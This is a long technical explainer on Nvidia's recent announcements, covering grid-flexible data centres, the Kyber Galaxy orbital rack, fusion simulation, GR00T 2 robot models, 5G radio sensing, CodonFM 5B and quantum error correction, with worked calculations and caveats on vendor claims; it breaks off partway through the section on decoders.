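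Some data centres already cut their power use under contract. In 2025 Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are strained. Google can do this more easily than most companies because it owns the data centres, writes the software and decides which of its jobs can wait. A cloud company that rents out GPUs has to get its customers to agree first, probably in return for a lower price.

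### What the owner gets in return

The main reward is a faster or larger connection. In September, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote such arrangements. Utilities may also pay for each cut or charge less for the connection.

The terms still vary from place to place. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that data centre companies and utilities both want agreements but are still looking for common operating guidelines. In October 2025 the US energy secretary proposed limiting connection studies to 60 days for large customers that accept cuts to their power. A Texas law from the same year requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected in an emergency, so these sites have to accept some interruptions even if they get nothing in return.

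In *3 principles to make AI data centers good grid citizens*, Baglino, Troy and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that well-planned data centres can make the electricity system more resilient and affordable. They work for Heron Power, Nvidia, Invenergy and Emerald AI, which all stand to gain from new data centres. Their argument is sound if a site pays its share of the grid's fixed costs and cuts its demand at the peak. If it doesn't cut demand on the hottest afternoon, the district in the earlier example is overloaded and other customers may lose power.

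A utility will therefore want penalties, and an owner should negotiate the limits before signing:

- the number of cuts a year, and the longest one
- how much notice the utility gives
- how the parties calculate the site's normal demand, from which they measure the cut
- when the obligation ends, for example once the utility has built the new line.

The owner should also keep control of which software makes the cuts. LeMagIT reports that Nvidia wants AI infrastructure operators to adopt its whole DSX stack, starting with the neoclouds. Adding chips from other suppliers will be easier at a site that can also respond through another company's software.

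### Kyber Galaxy: a data centre rack for orbit

Data centres in orbit do not need a grid connection. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of the NVL72 rack for these data centres, in partnership with SpaceX. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reported an exclusive hardware commitment between the two companies in August.

Kyber Galaxy has the same GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections as the rack used on the ground. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives its size and weight as one-third of that rack's. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, puts the weight at roughly half a metric ton. That figure presumably excludes the solar panels and radiators.

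Engineers had to solve several problems that do not arise on the ground. Charged particles can flip a bit in a chip's memory, called a single-event upset, so the system has to detect the error and recover. In a vacuum, some plastics and glues release gases that can settle on lenses and other surfaces, so Nvidia chose materials that release little gas. It also removed the cables, which saves space and leaves fewer parts to shake loose during launch.

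杨 points out that Kyber Galaxy is a reference design and a joint project, and that no large data centre is operating in space. According to ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026), the first system is due to reach orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027, and the partners want to expand in 2028. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX's Starship rocket will carry the systems on its Starmind satellites. A delay to the rocket or the satellites would also delay the computers.

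#### How large the radiators have to be

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries it away. In a vacuum the satellite can only radiate it, so liquid takes the heat from the chips to large panels that unfold in orbit. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a flat panel radiates from both sides:

*P* = 2 × *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

Here *A* is the panel's area and *T* is its temperature in kelvin. The emissivity *ε* is the panel's radiation as a share of the theoretical maximum, about 0.9 for a good coating. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

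At 330 kelvin, or 57 °C, each square metre of panel radiates about 1,210 watts. A rack that draws 200 kilowatts therefore needs about 165 square metres, a little less than a singles tennis court. Because of the fourth power, the temperature makes a large difference:

| Panel temperature | Area for 200 kilowatts |
|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 242 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 165 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 131 m² |

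Hotter panels can be smaller, but the chips have to be hotter than the panels, so the designers cannot raise the panel temperature much further. The calculation also leaves out sunlight and heat from the Earth. If one side of the panel absorbs 180 watts per square metre from the Earth, the area at 330 kelvin rises to about 194 square metres. For comparison, the main cooling system of the International Space Station can remove about 70 kilowatts.

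The solar panels have to be larger still. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it need about 490 square metres to supply 200 kilowatts. In an ordinary low orbit, the satellite spends up to 35 minutes of each 95-minute circuit in the Earth's shadow. A battery to cover that time would need to hold about 117 kilowatt-hours and could weigh more than the computer. Satellites can avoid most of the shadow by following the line between day and night.

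#### What it would cost to launch

A complete satellite might weigh about 3 tonnes: 0.5 for the computer, 0.8 for the radiators, 1 for the solar panels and 0.7 for everything else. These are rough assumptions, since SpaceX and Nvidia have not given a total. The launch cost then depends on the price per kilogram:

| Price per kilogram | Basis | Launch of 3 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | SpaceX's price in 2025 for small satellites that share a rocket | $19.5 million |
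| $1,500 | A common estimate for a fully loaded Falcon Heavy | $4.5 million |
| $200 | Google's 2025 projection for the mid-2030s | $0.6 million |

SpaceX's launch costs are lower than its prices, so it may pay less than the first two rows suggest. On Earth, supplying 200 kilowatts for five years costs about $700,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launching the satellite would therefore cost less than the electricity it saves only if the launch price were near $200 per kilogram. Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they studied satellites for the company's AI chips.

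Free electricity would not save much, because five years of power costs only a seventh as much as a rack, at the $5 million per rack assumed earlier for Foxconn's output. Operators in orbit would gain more from avoiding the years-long wait for a grid connection, if SpaceX could build and launch enough satellites. Matching the racks of a one-gigawatt site would take 3,200 satellites, or 96 Starship flights if each carried 100 tonnes.

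#### Supporters and sceptics

杨 reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, thinks a fully reusable Starship could make computing in orbit economically attractive. Nvidia expects demand to outgrow what data centres on the ground can supply. It also sees a use for computers in orbit that process images from other satellites without first sending them to Earth. For example, a system that detects forest fires could send down a fire's coordinates within seconds instead of sending thousands of pictures. This seems the more convincing use, since the data are already in orbit and little has to be sent down.

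Dent (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* that experts have doubts about Musk's plans. Repairs are one good reason for doubt. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a 72-GPU system would have six or seven such faults a year. Many need only a restart, but a broken part that a technician could replace on Earth would stay broken in orbit. The owner also could not upgrade the chips.

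Radiation may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Google exposed its AI chips to a proton beam and found that their memory, the most sensitive part, worked normally up to nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 GPU, which has since run and trained small AI models. Kyber Galaxy uses different chips and produces almost 300 times as much heat as one H100, so neither test shows whether it would work in orbit.

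Software should cause fewer problems, because Kyber Galaxy runs CUDA like Nvidia's other systems. A company considering the system can develop its programs on the ground and decide later whether to run them in orbit. It should not count on orbital capacity for any project before 2028, and would do well to wait for data on the first system's power, temperature and faults.

### Simulating fusion with cuPlasma

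Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atoms such as hydrogen into heavier ones such as helium and releases energy. The fuel must be hot enough to become plasma, an electrically charged gas. Researchers can hold the plasma in place with magnets, or compress a small fuel target so fast that it fuses before it flies apart. They need simulations for both methods because experiments are expensive and instruments cannot measure everything that happens inside the plasma.

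Nvidia's new fusion simulation software, cuPlasma, computes how plasma responds to magnetic fields and radiation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026). Such programs typically divide space into small cells and store the density, temperature, movement and magnetic field in each one. They calculate how the cells affect their neighbours over a tiny time step, and repeat this many thousands of times.

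Nvidia is developing cuPlasma with two companies and three national laboratories, presumably the three in this table:

| Partner | Work with Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Pacific Fusion | Simulates targets that a strong electrical pulse compresses |
| Inertia Enterprises | Helps to develop cuPlasma; the company plans a laser-driven power plant |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Calculates how laser beams travel in the National Ignition Facility |
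| Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | Studies instabilities that can stop the reaction |
| Savannah River National Laboratory | Models the fuel cycle |

#### What "30 times faster" means

In Nvidia's test, a three-dimensional simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells took just over four days on 60 Rubin GPUs, compared with four months on 60 CPU-based systems. Nvidia's claim for the Vera RTX Pro server also uses computers without GPUs as the baseline. EconoTimes does not identify the CPUs or say whether the GPUs and the CPU-based systems ran the same program. Nvidia also claims that two-dimensional simulations run up to 60 times faster on one GPU.

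The energy saving is probably smaller than the time saving. If each GPU draws 3.15 kilowatts, its share of an NVL72 rack's power, and each CPU system draws 1 kilowatt, the GPUs use about 18 megawatt-hours for the whole simulation, about a tenth of the 176 the CPUs use.

Researchers can use the extra speed to run more simulations or finer ones, but finer detail takes much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve too, because otherwise a wave in the plasma could cross a whole cell in one step. Together, these changes increase the work 16-fold. In the same four months, a program that is 30 times as fast can make its cells only about 2.3 times narrower, because the fourth root of 30 is about 2.3. Running 30 different designs will often be more useful.

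#### Checking the results against experiments

A fast simulation can still be wrong. Developers first check that the program solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing its results with exact solutions and by repeating a run with smaller cells. Then they compare the simulated temperatures, X-ray images and number of neutrons with measurements from an experiment to check whether those equations describe a real plasma.

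The comparison is most convincing when researchers make their prediction in advance, because they cannot adjust the program to fit the result. Livermore's scientists did this before the experiment of 5 December 2022, in which the National Ignition Facility first got more energy out of a target than its lasers had put in. They combined simulations with earlier measurements and estimated a 74% chance of success. Breakthrough Energy's *The world’s fastest supercomputer is accelerating efforts to bring star power to* describes the role of supercomputers in the laboratory's fusion research. Nvidia's figures for cuPlasma cover only its speed, so a buyer or funder should ask for predictions made before an experiment.

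Measurements can also improve AI models that estimate the results of a full simulation more quickly. NVIDIA describes a General Atomics digital twin of a reactor that includes three such models, trained on both experiments and simulations. These models are useful for trying many settings, but less reliable for conditions unlike those in their training data.

Nvidia is also joining a project to build a digital twin of SPARC, a magnetic fusion machine in Massachusetts. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* explains that the company uses digital twins first to design the machine and later to plan its experiments. Once SPARC is operating, its measurements will show where the twin is wrong.

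#### How far this is from a power plant

Faster simulation shortens only part of the work. Suppose a team needs ten rounds of design, each with four months of simulation and three months of building and testing, for a total of 70 months. If simulations run 30 times as fast, the project takes about 31 months, making it 2.2 times as fast overall. After that, the team can save time only by building and testing faster.

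The remaining problems are largely engineering problems. In the 2022 experiment, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the reaction released 3.15, but firing the lasers took about 300 megajoules from the grid. Pacific Fusion's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2025) sets a harder goal for the company's machine, which must release at least 100 megajoules of fusion energy and more than the whole system stores.

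Even that would not be enough for a power plant. If a machine stores 80 megajoules and releases 100 as heat, a turbine that converts 40% of the heat produces 40 megajoules of electricity, half of what the next shot needs. A plant for a 100-megawatt data centre would need 250 megawatts of heat, or two and a half 100-megajoule shots every second, plus the heat needed to power the plant itself. It would also need materials that withstand years of neutron bombardment, and a way to produce its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most designs use as fuel. Engineers can use simulations to help choose among solutions, but they still have to build and test them.

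Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in 2025 that it expected its first commercial plant, in Virginia, to deliver electricity in the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy half of the plant's planned 400 megawatts. A company that needs power for a data centre before then would do better to negotiate with its utility and treat any fusion contract as additional supply.

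## Putting robots, wireless sensing and medical systems to work

Robots learn slowly on real hardware because every attempt takes time and mistakes can break things. Nvidia's robotics software moves most of the practice into simulation. In Washington, the company promoted new models for robots, software that turns a 5G network into a kind of radar, and tools for medical research. Some robots trained in simulation already work in warehouses, while most of the medical projects are still in the laboratory.

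### From simulation to the factory floor

A robot that pushes memory modules into server boards would typically go through four stages:

1. **Generate training data.** People do the job on camera or steer the robot by remote control. Nvidia's Cosmos models, which generate and predict video of physical scenes, can add variations, such as different lighting. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* gives the training data for Cosmos 3 as 767 million images, 348 million videos of real movement and 8 million samples of actions.
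2. **Train in simulation.** Isaac Lab, Nvidia's open-source training software, runs thousands of simulated robots at once. If 4,000 of them practise for an hour, they collect 167 days of experience.
3. **Run the model on the robot.** An onboard computer avoids network delays. Many robots use Nvidia's Jetson Thor. IGX Thor is a related computer for industrial and medical machines, with extra safety functions.
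4. **Test on site.** Friction, light and worn parts never match the simulation exactly. Engineers start slowly, behind a barrier, and use the failures for further training.

The second stage has improved recently. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 in a test of handling objects by sight, so a ten-hour run could take four hours. The new version also works more closely with Newton, a physics engine that can simulate cables and cloth, which matters in a server factory because many of the parts bend.

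An NVIDIA guide describes the process for an earlier robot model, GR00T N1.7. It ends with a "closed-loop" test, in which the model has to deal with the results of its own movements. This is harder than copying a recording because a small error can put the robot in a position that none of the demonstrations covered. The guide's example runs in simulation, so the buyer still has to do the fourth stage.

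### GR00T 2 predicts the scene as well as the movement

Most earlier robot models take camera images and an instruction and produce a movement. GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented at a robotics conference on 9 November, is a world action model, meaning it predicts the robot's next movements and the next camera images together. When the robot pushes a memory module into a slot, the model predicts both the path of the hand and how the module will look as it slides in.

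The design lets the model learn from videos of people, which show what happens to objects when a hand moves them but contain no commands for a robot's motors. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of this research, explains that models learn prediction from these videos and get movements a machine can carry out from robot recordings. Nvidia did not invent this idea, since the survey also covers older models built on it, such as GR-1.

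Nvidia used 402,730 hours of video of people at work, 10,184 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots, according to Antipov (2026) in *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*. Only about 5% of the material came from robots. In one experiment, adding more human video raised a progress score on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%, according to 易玉琴 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The score presumably counts partly finished tasks, so the share of completed ones may be lower.

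Nvidia also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never done:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

Docca's article also says that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration. This figure differs from the 40% in the table because it counts a task as completed even if most attempts failed.

The five demonstrations took less than three minutes, and the extra training took about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090 graphics card. A company with a new type of robot should expect more work, because the model first needs general movement data from that type.

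Precise assembly is harder. Using a pair of dexterous robot hands, GR00T 2 successfully installed memory modules for Nvidia's GB300 systems in 85% of attempts. At that rate, if a board needs eight modules, the robot would complete only 27% of boards without a mistake. Further training by trial and error raised success on three precise insertion tasks to between 88% and 96%. At 96% per module, the robot would complete 72% of boards without a mistake, and at 99.9% it would complete 99%.

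Nvidia planned to release the model's weights and code in December, but had not named a licence by mid-November (Maldonado, 2026, *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*). Robot makers should read the licence before designing a product around the model.

### The toy-assembly test

In an Nvidia test, a robot tried to assemble a toy plane, a toy tractor and a toy car 100 times each. Using GR00T 2 alone, the robot succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. With a reasoning agent added, it succeeded 98 times with the plane and 97 times with each of the others.

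The agent divides the job into steps, checks the result of each and decides what to do if a part falls. GR00T 2 makes the movements. The gain from 84 to 97 successes in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance, as the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are roughly 75% to 91% and 91% to 99%.

Simple retries could explain much of it. If each attempt succeeds 84% of the time, allowing one retry raises the overall success rate to 97%. At 71% per attempt, allowing up to two retries raises it to 98%. This assumes that the agent detects every failure and that the robot can start again. The robot can pick up a dropped toy wheel but cannot repair a bent pin on a server board, so the gain in a factory may be smaller.

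Neither Antipov nor 易玉琴 names the robot, defines a successful assembly or gives the time per toy. A buyer should ask Nvidia for all three and ask whether anyone helped the robot during an attempt. A robot that needs three tries may be too slow for a production line even if it eventually assembles the toy perfectly.

General-purpose models can also control robots directly, but they are slow. 易玉琴 reports that in an Nvidia study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in the simulated test RoboLab-120 and took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action. GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version of GR00T 2 with 2 billion parameters, takes 0.124 seconds per prediction on a humanoid's Jetson Thor, so it could make about 150 predictions in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to decide on one action. This difference is a good reason to use a general model for planning and a specialised one to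 control movement.

The division may not last. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated test with two-armed robots, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Robot makers would benefit from keeping the planning model easy to replace.

### Which robots are already at work

Nvidia's robotics partnerships range from machines that customers use every day to projects that are just starting. Agility's two-legged robot Digit is the clearest working case among the humanoids. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Agility trained Digit with Isaac Lab and has deployed it with the logistics company GXO and the car-parts maker Schaeffler. Skild AI's work with Foxconn, described in GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*, is at an earlier stage.

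| Company | Robot and task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | Digit moves containers in warehouses and factories | Working deployments |
| Boston Dynamics | Spot inspects industrial sites; Stretch unloads lorries | In commercial use for years |
| Boston Dynamics | The humanoid Atlas | Early deployments; in January 2026, parent company Hyundai planned to use it in car production from 2028 |
| Aigen | Solar-powered robots remove weeds | At work on some US farms in 2025, on a small scale |
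| Skild AI | Precise assembly on Foxconn's lines for Nvidia's Blackwell systems | Joint project, with no published output |
| Foxconn | GR00T 2 in server production | Introduction under way, with no published output |
| Siemens and Nexuni | GR00T 2 for industrial tasks and laundry | Evaluation and tests |

The working deployments are older than GR00T 2, so they support the case for training in simulation but provide no evidence about the new model. Foxconn, which is also due to build Nvidia's data-centre containers in Houston, could provide the first useful evidence by reporting parts per hour, the share that people have to redo, and the hours between stoppages.

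A factory also has to protect its staff. Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary robot arm safe, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was not written for machines that have to balance, and a separate standard for them was still being prepared in 2025. Until it is ready, a barrier between humanoids and people is the simplest protection, though it removes some of the advantage of a human-shaped robot.

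Alpamayo 2 Edge, another open Nvidia model, extends the company's self-driving software from passenger cars to industrial vehicles, humanoids and four-legged robots. At 2 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on the machine's own computer, and it is available now, 杨 reports.

### Detecting objects with 5G signals

A 5G mast constantly sends out radio signals, some of which bounce off cars, buildings and drones. NVIDIA's Aerial Sense, an open-source set of software, data and sample programs, uses these reflections to detect and track objects without separate radar equipment (NVIDIA, 2026).

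The delay of an echo gives the distance. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so if the echo returns to the mast after a time *t*, the object is at a distance of

distance = *c* × *t* / 2.

A drone 300 metres from the mast returns a radio echo after two millionths of a second. The drone's movement shifts the frequency of the echo, which gives its speed towards or away from the mast. At 3.5 gigahertz, a common 5G frequency, a drone approaching at 10 metres a second shifts it by about 233 hertz. An array of antennas measures the drone's direction, because the echo reaches each antenna at a slightly different moment.

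The bandwidth of the radio channel limits the detail. Two objects at the same angle and speed must be at least *c* / (2 × bandwidth) apart before their echoes separate, where *c* is the speed of light. With a 100-megahertz channel, that distance is 1.5 metres, which is enough to tell two cars apart but too coarse to show the shape of a person.

Echoes from buildings are far stronger than those from a small drone. Radar engineers have long removed building echoes with moving target indication (MTI), which filters out stationary objects. Nvidia's Neural MTI does this with AI. Filtering by movement can also hide a hovering drone or a parked vehicle, so a trial should include both.

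In Blackman (2026), *From missiles to pizzas*, the network supplier Ericsson explains how several 5G masts could work together as a distributed radar. The industry had planned sensing for 6G, but it decided to start earlier because cheap military drones were spreading.

#### What "up to 1.4 times" means

*NVIDIA Advances Wireless Networks as Platforms for Physical AI* (Velayutham, 2026) claims "up to 1.4x better detection accuracy" than methods that combine sensing and communication without accelerated computing. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA introduces wireless sensing software for physical AI* (2026) describes this as Nvidia's own estimate.

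If accuracy means the share of objects found, the new method would find 84 of 100 drones if the older one found 60, for example. The older method cannot have found more than 71, since 1.4 times any higher number would exceed 100. It was therefore either fairly weak or a good method tested under difficult conditions.

The number of false alarms matters just as much, because any detector finds more drones if its operator makes it more sensitive. If the system checked the sky ten times a second and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, the guards would get 864 false alarms a day. An airport should ask how many drones the system finds, and at what distance, at a rate of false alarms its staff can handle.

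#### What the trials test

| Trial | What it tests | Evidence for sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, Verizon and Nvidia | Drone detection with existing 5G equipment | Direct, though only a demonstration |
| Booz Allen | 5G, sensing and computing on shared equipment at 10 government sites | Direct, once it publishes results |
| T-Mobile, Nokia and AEG | AI services at stadiums and live events | Little |
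| Highway 9 | Private 5G and nearby computers that help mobile robots find their way in car factories | Little |

*NetSense drone tracking runs on Verizon's existing 5G network* (de Looper, 2026) describes the Lockheed test, which is the most relevant because it used 5G equipment not modified for sensing. If this works reliably, an operator could cover a city without putting up new masts.

The T-Mobile and Highway 9 projects belong to AI Aerial, Nvidia's wider software for mobile networks. A robot that gets its route over 5G uses the network to communicate, which does not require analyzing echoes. Success in these projects would help a factory that wants connected robots, but it would not support the 1.4 figure.

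Booz Allen's pilots, which include three security exercises, may also show whether a network can sense its surroundings while it carries normal traffic, a question Velayutham raises. If sensing takes 5% of the transmission time, for instance, customers lose about 5% of the capacity when the network is full. Researchers will also be able to study this at a 6G test centre that Northeastern University is planning with Nvidia for up to 3,000 users in its first three years.

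#### The privacy question

A mobile network with radio sensing could still detect people who switch off their phones to avoid tracking, because their bodies reflect radio waves. Kaur (2026), in *Nvidia opens up 5G sensing as standards body sets no privacy fix*, reports that 3GPP, the organization that writes technical standards for mobile networks, studied the privacy risks of sensing and agreed not to specify a remedy. Operators and lawmakers will have to set the limits instead.

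Although an echo contains no name, a track from a particular front door to a particular office every morning is enough to identify an unknown person. An operator could also match the track to a phone or a camera image. In 2025 researchers in Karlsruhe showed that the signals alone may be enough, when they identified 197 volunteers almost without error from the way their bodies affected Wi-Fi. The volunteers were indoors and close to the equipment, so this would be much harder with a 5G mast across the street.

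A site owner can reduce the risk by limiting sensing to the area that needs it, such as the airspace above a fence, and by deleting tracks that don't set off an alarm. The contract with the network operator should also forbid combining tracks with phone records, since the standard will not prevent it.

### CodonFM 5B and silent mutations

Cells build proteins from instructions in RNA, which they read in groups of three letters called codons. Each codon stands for an amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks, or marks where the protein ends. There are 61 codons for 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one. A mutation that swaps one codon for another with the same meaning is called silent, because the protein keeps the same sequence. The new codon may still change how much protein the cell makes or how long the RNA lasts.

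CodonFM 5B is Nvidia's open model for these effects. It treats codons somewhat as a language model treats words. During training, it learns to predict hidden codons from the rest of the sequence. A codon may be harmful if the model gives it a very low probability at its position. Nvidia trained the first CodonFM models, in 2025, on about 130 million gene sequences from more than 20,000 species. CodonFM 5B has 5 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest of those earlier models.

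The same ability helps design medicines. A protein of 100 amino acids with three possible codons each has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible RNA sequences, far too many to test. A model can suggest a few hundred that are likely to produce a lot of protein for a laboratory to try. 杨 reports that researchers have used CodonFM 5B in work on vaccines, antibodies and CAR-T, a treatment that alters a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Therna Biosciences is exploring the model for new therapies.

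NVIDIA's launch summary gives no benchmark results, so it offers no evidence that the larger model predicts better than the 1-billion-parameter version. A laboratory should compare the two on mutations with known effects that were not in either model's training data. For RNA design, it should measure how much protein the suggested sequences produce in real cells.

When harmful mutations are rare, even a model with a good score can be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose 20 of 10,000 silent mutations cause disease, and a model correctly classifies 90% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It finds 18 of the 20 but also flags 998 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are right. A researcher could still use it to narrow 10,000 candidates to 1,016, but its warnings would be too unreliable to serve as diagnoses.

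### Research agents and laboratory robots

Verily, a health company that began at Google, is building a research assistant for this kind of search. According to 杨, it analyses disease risks, looks for genetic changes worth studying and collects the scientific evidence. The agents run on Verily's platform Pre, where OpenShell limits what they can reach. They suggest what to study and do not treat patients. A research group could test the assistant on a disease whose genetic causes are already known, and count how many of those causes it finds and how many of its references support its findings.

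Medra, Danaher and Tecan connect agents to laboratory equipment, such as microscopes and liquid-handling machines. Medra's agent, the AI Experimentalist, goes furthest, because it uses the results of one round of experiments to choose the conditions for the next. If a round takes eight hours, a robot running around the clock can complete three a day, compared with one for a team on a normal shift.

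Faster experiments also produce more false discoveries. If an agent tests 20 conditions that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. The agent may then spend the next ten rounds refining an effect that does not exist. A laboratory can guard against this by making the agent repeat each promising result before continuing, preferably with fresh samples and on another machine.

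### Medical robots and their regulators

Hospital delivery robots are the closest to patients. According to The Robot Report, Foxconn is introducing its nursing assistant, Nurabot, in several hospitals and long-term care homes. Nurabot delivers medicines and samples, so nurses walk less. Foxconn used Isaac for Healthcare, Nvidia's tools for simulating and training medical robots.

Robots that treat patients on their own are much further away. NVIDIA's release announces a collaboration with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds risky medical research, to support developing autonomous medical robots. The summary links this work to bringing specialised care closer to patients, but names no operation, hospital or trial date. ARPA-H already has a programme for robots that could remove blood clots from the brain without a specialist at the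 controls. Such a robot could help people who live hours from a large hospital, because brain tissue dies within minutes of losing its blood supply.

The best published results show that autonomous surgery is still at an early stage. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University performed a key part of gallbladder surgery on eight organs from dead pigs without human control, and succeeded every time. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, and dead organs do not bleed or move with breathing as a living patient's do.

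| Project | Distance from patients | What US regulators would require |
|---|---|---|
| CodonFM 5B | A research tool; medicines designed with it would normally need years of trials | Nothing for the model in research; permission for human trials and later approval for each medicine |
| Verily's research agents | Research only | Privacy rules for health records; possibly a review as a medical device if doctors use the results to diagnose |
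| Laboratory robots | In laboratories | Nothing for early research; good laboratory practice for safety studies that support a new medicine |
| Nurabot | In hospitals, as a carrier | Probably no device approval for deliveries; a review if it measures or treats |
| Autonomous medical robots | In development | Permission for human trials, then approval as a medical device |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would expect tests of an autonomous robot on models and animals before allowing a trial with people, and an ethics board would also have to approve the trial. Surgeons steer most of the surgical robots in hospitals today, and many of these robots reached the market because they resembled earlier devices. A robot that makes its own decisions has no close predecessor, so its maker would probably need clinical evidence that it is safe and works. The maker would also have to show that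 staff can take over in time when the robot fails, which is difficult in a hospital that bought it for lack of a specialist.

Software updates also need a plan, because retraining a model can improve most of a robot's movements but make another worse. The FDA lets manufacturers describe changes in advance, along with the tests each one must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. A developer who starts with Nvidia's tools should keep every version of the model, the simulation and the training data from the first day, because the regulator may ask which versions produced the robot in the trial.

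## Correcting errors in quantum computers

A quantum computer could simulate molecules and materials that are too complex for conventional computers, but its parts make too many errors for long calculations. A conventional computer has to find those errors while the quantum computer runs. In Washington, Nvidia announced that Groq 3 LPX, its rack for fast inference, is unexpectedly good at finding them. Nvidia calls the result a breakthrough and says it speeds progress towards the US Department of Energy's quantum computing targets.

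### Why quantum bits fail

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. Heat, stray fields or an imperfect control pulse can swap the 0 and the 1 (a bit flip) or disturb the relation between them (a phase flip). In many current machines, roughly one in 1,000 operations on a pair of qubits goes wrong. At that rate, a program of 1,000 such operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 almost never does.

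Ordinary computers protect data by copying it, but the laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. As Preskill (2026) explains in *Quantum error correction gets real*, the solution is to spread the information in one "logical" qubit over a shared state of many physical qubits, so that a disturbance affecting only a few of them cannot reach the information.

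A three-qubit code shows the principle, though it protects only against bit flips. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits agree and whether the second and third agree, without measuring the value of any single qubit. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has probably flipped. The correction fails when two or more qubits flip together, which happens in only about 0.03% of cases if each qubit flips 1% of the time.

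### How many physical qubits one logical qubit needs

The best-known full code is the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid and checks small groups of neighbours for both kinds of flip. Its distance *d* is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without setting off any check. A logical qubit of distance *d* takes *d*² qubits for the data and *d*² − 1 for the checks. The usual estimate of its error rate is

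logical error rate ≈ *A* (*p*/*p*th)^((*d*+1)/2).

Here *p* is the physical error rate and *p*th is the threshold, about 1% for the surface code. The constant *A* depends on the details of the code and the decoder. The table leaves *A* aside:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical error rate if *p* is a tenth of the threshold | If *p* is half the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
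| 7 | 97 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16 |
| 11 | 241 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 64 |
| 15 | 449 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 256 |

Better qubits therefore greatly reduce the number of qubits needed. Above the threshold, a larger code increases the overall error rate because it adds errors faster than it can correct them.

Newer codes need fewer qubits. The gross code, named after the old word for 144, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12. Including its 144 check qubits, it needs 24 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 287 for a surface code of the same distance. But it needs connections between distant qubits, and its errors are harder to decode.

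### What the decoder has to do in time

The checks can also give wrong results, so the machine repeats them, about once every microsecond in superconducting computers. A program called the decoder uses the results of many rounds of checks to work out which errors most likely caused them. Different sets of errors can produce the same results, so the decoder can guess wrong, which leaves an error in the logical qubit. A more accurate decoder therefore lowers the logical error rate without changing the qubits.

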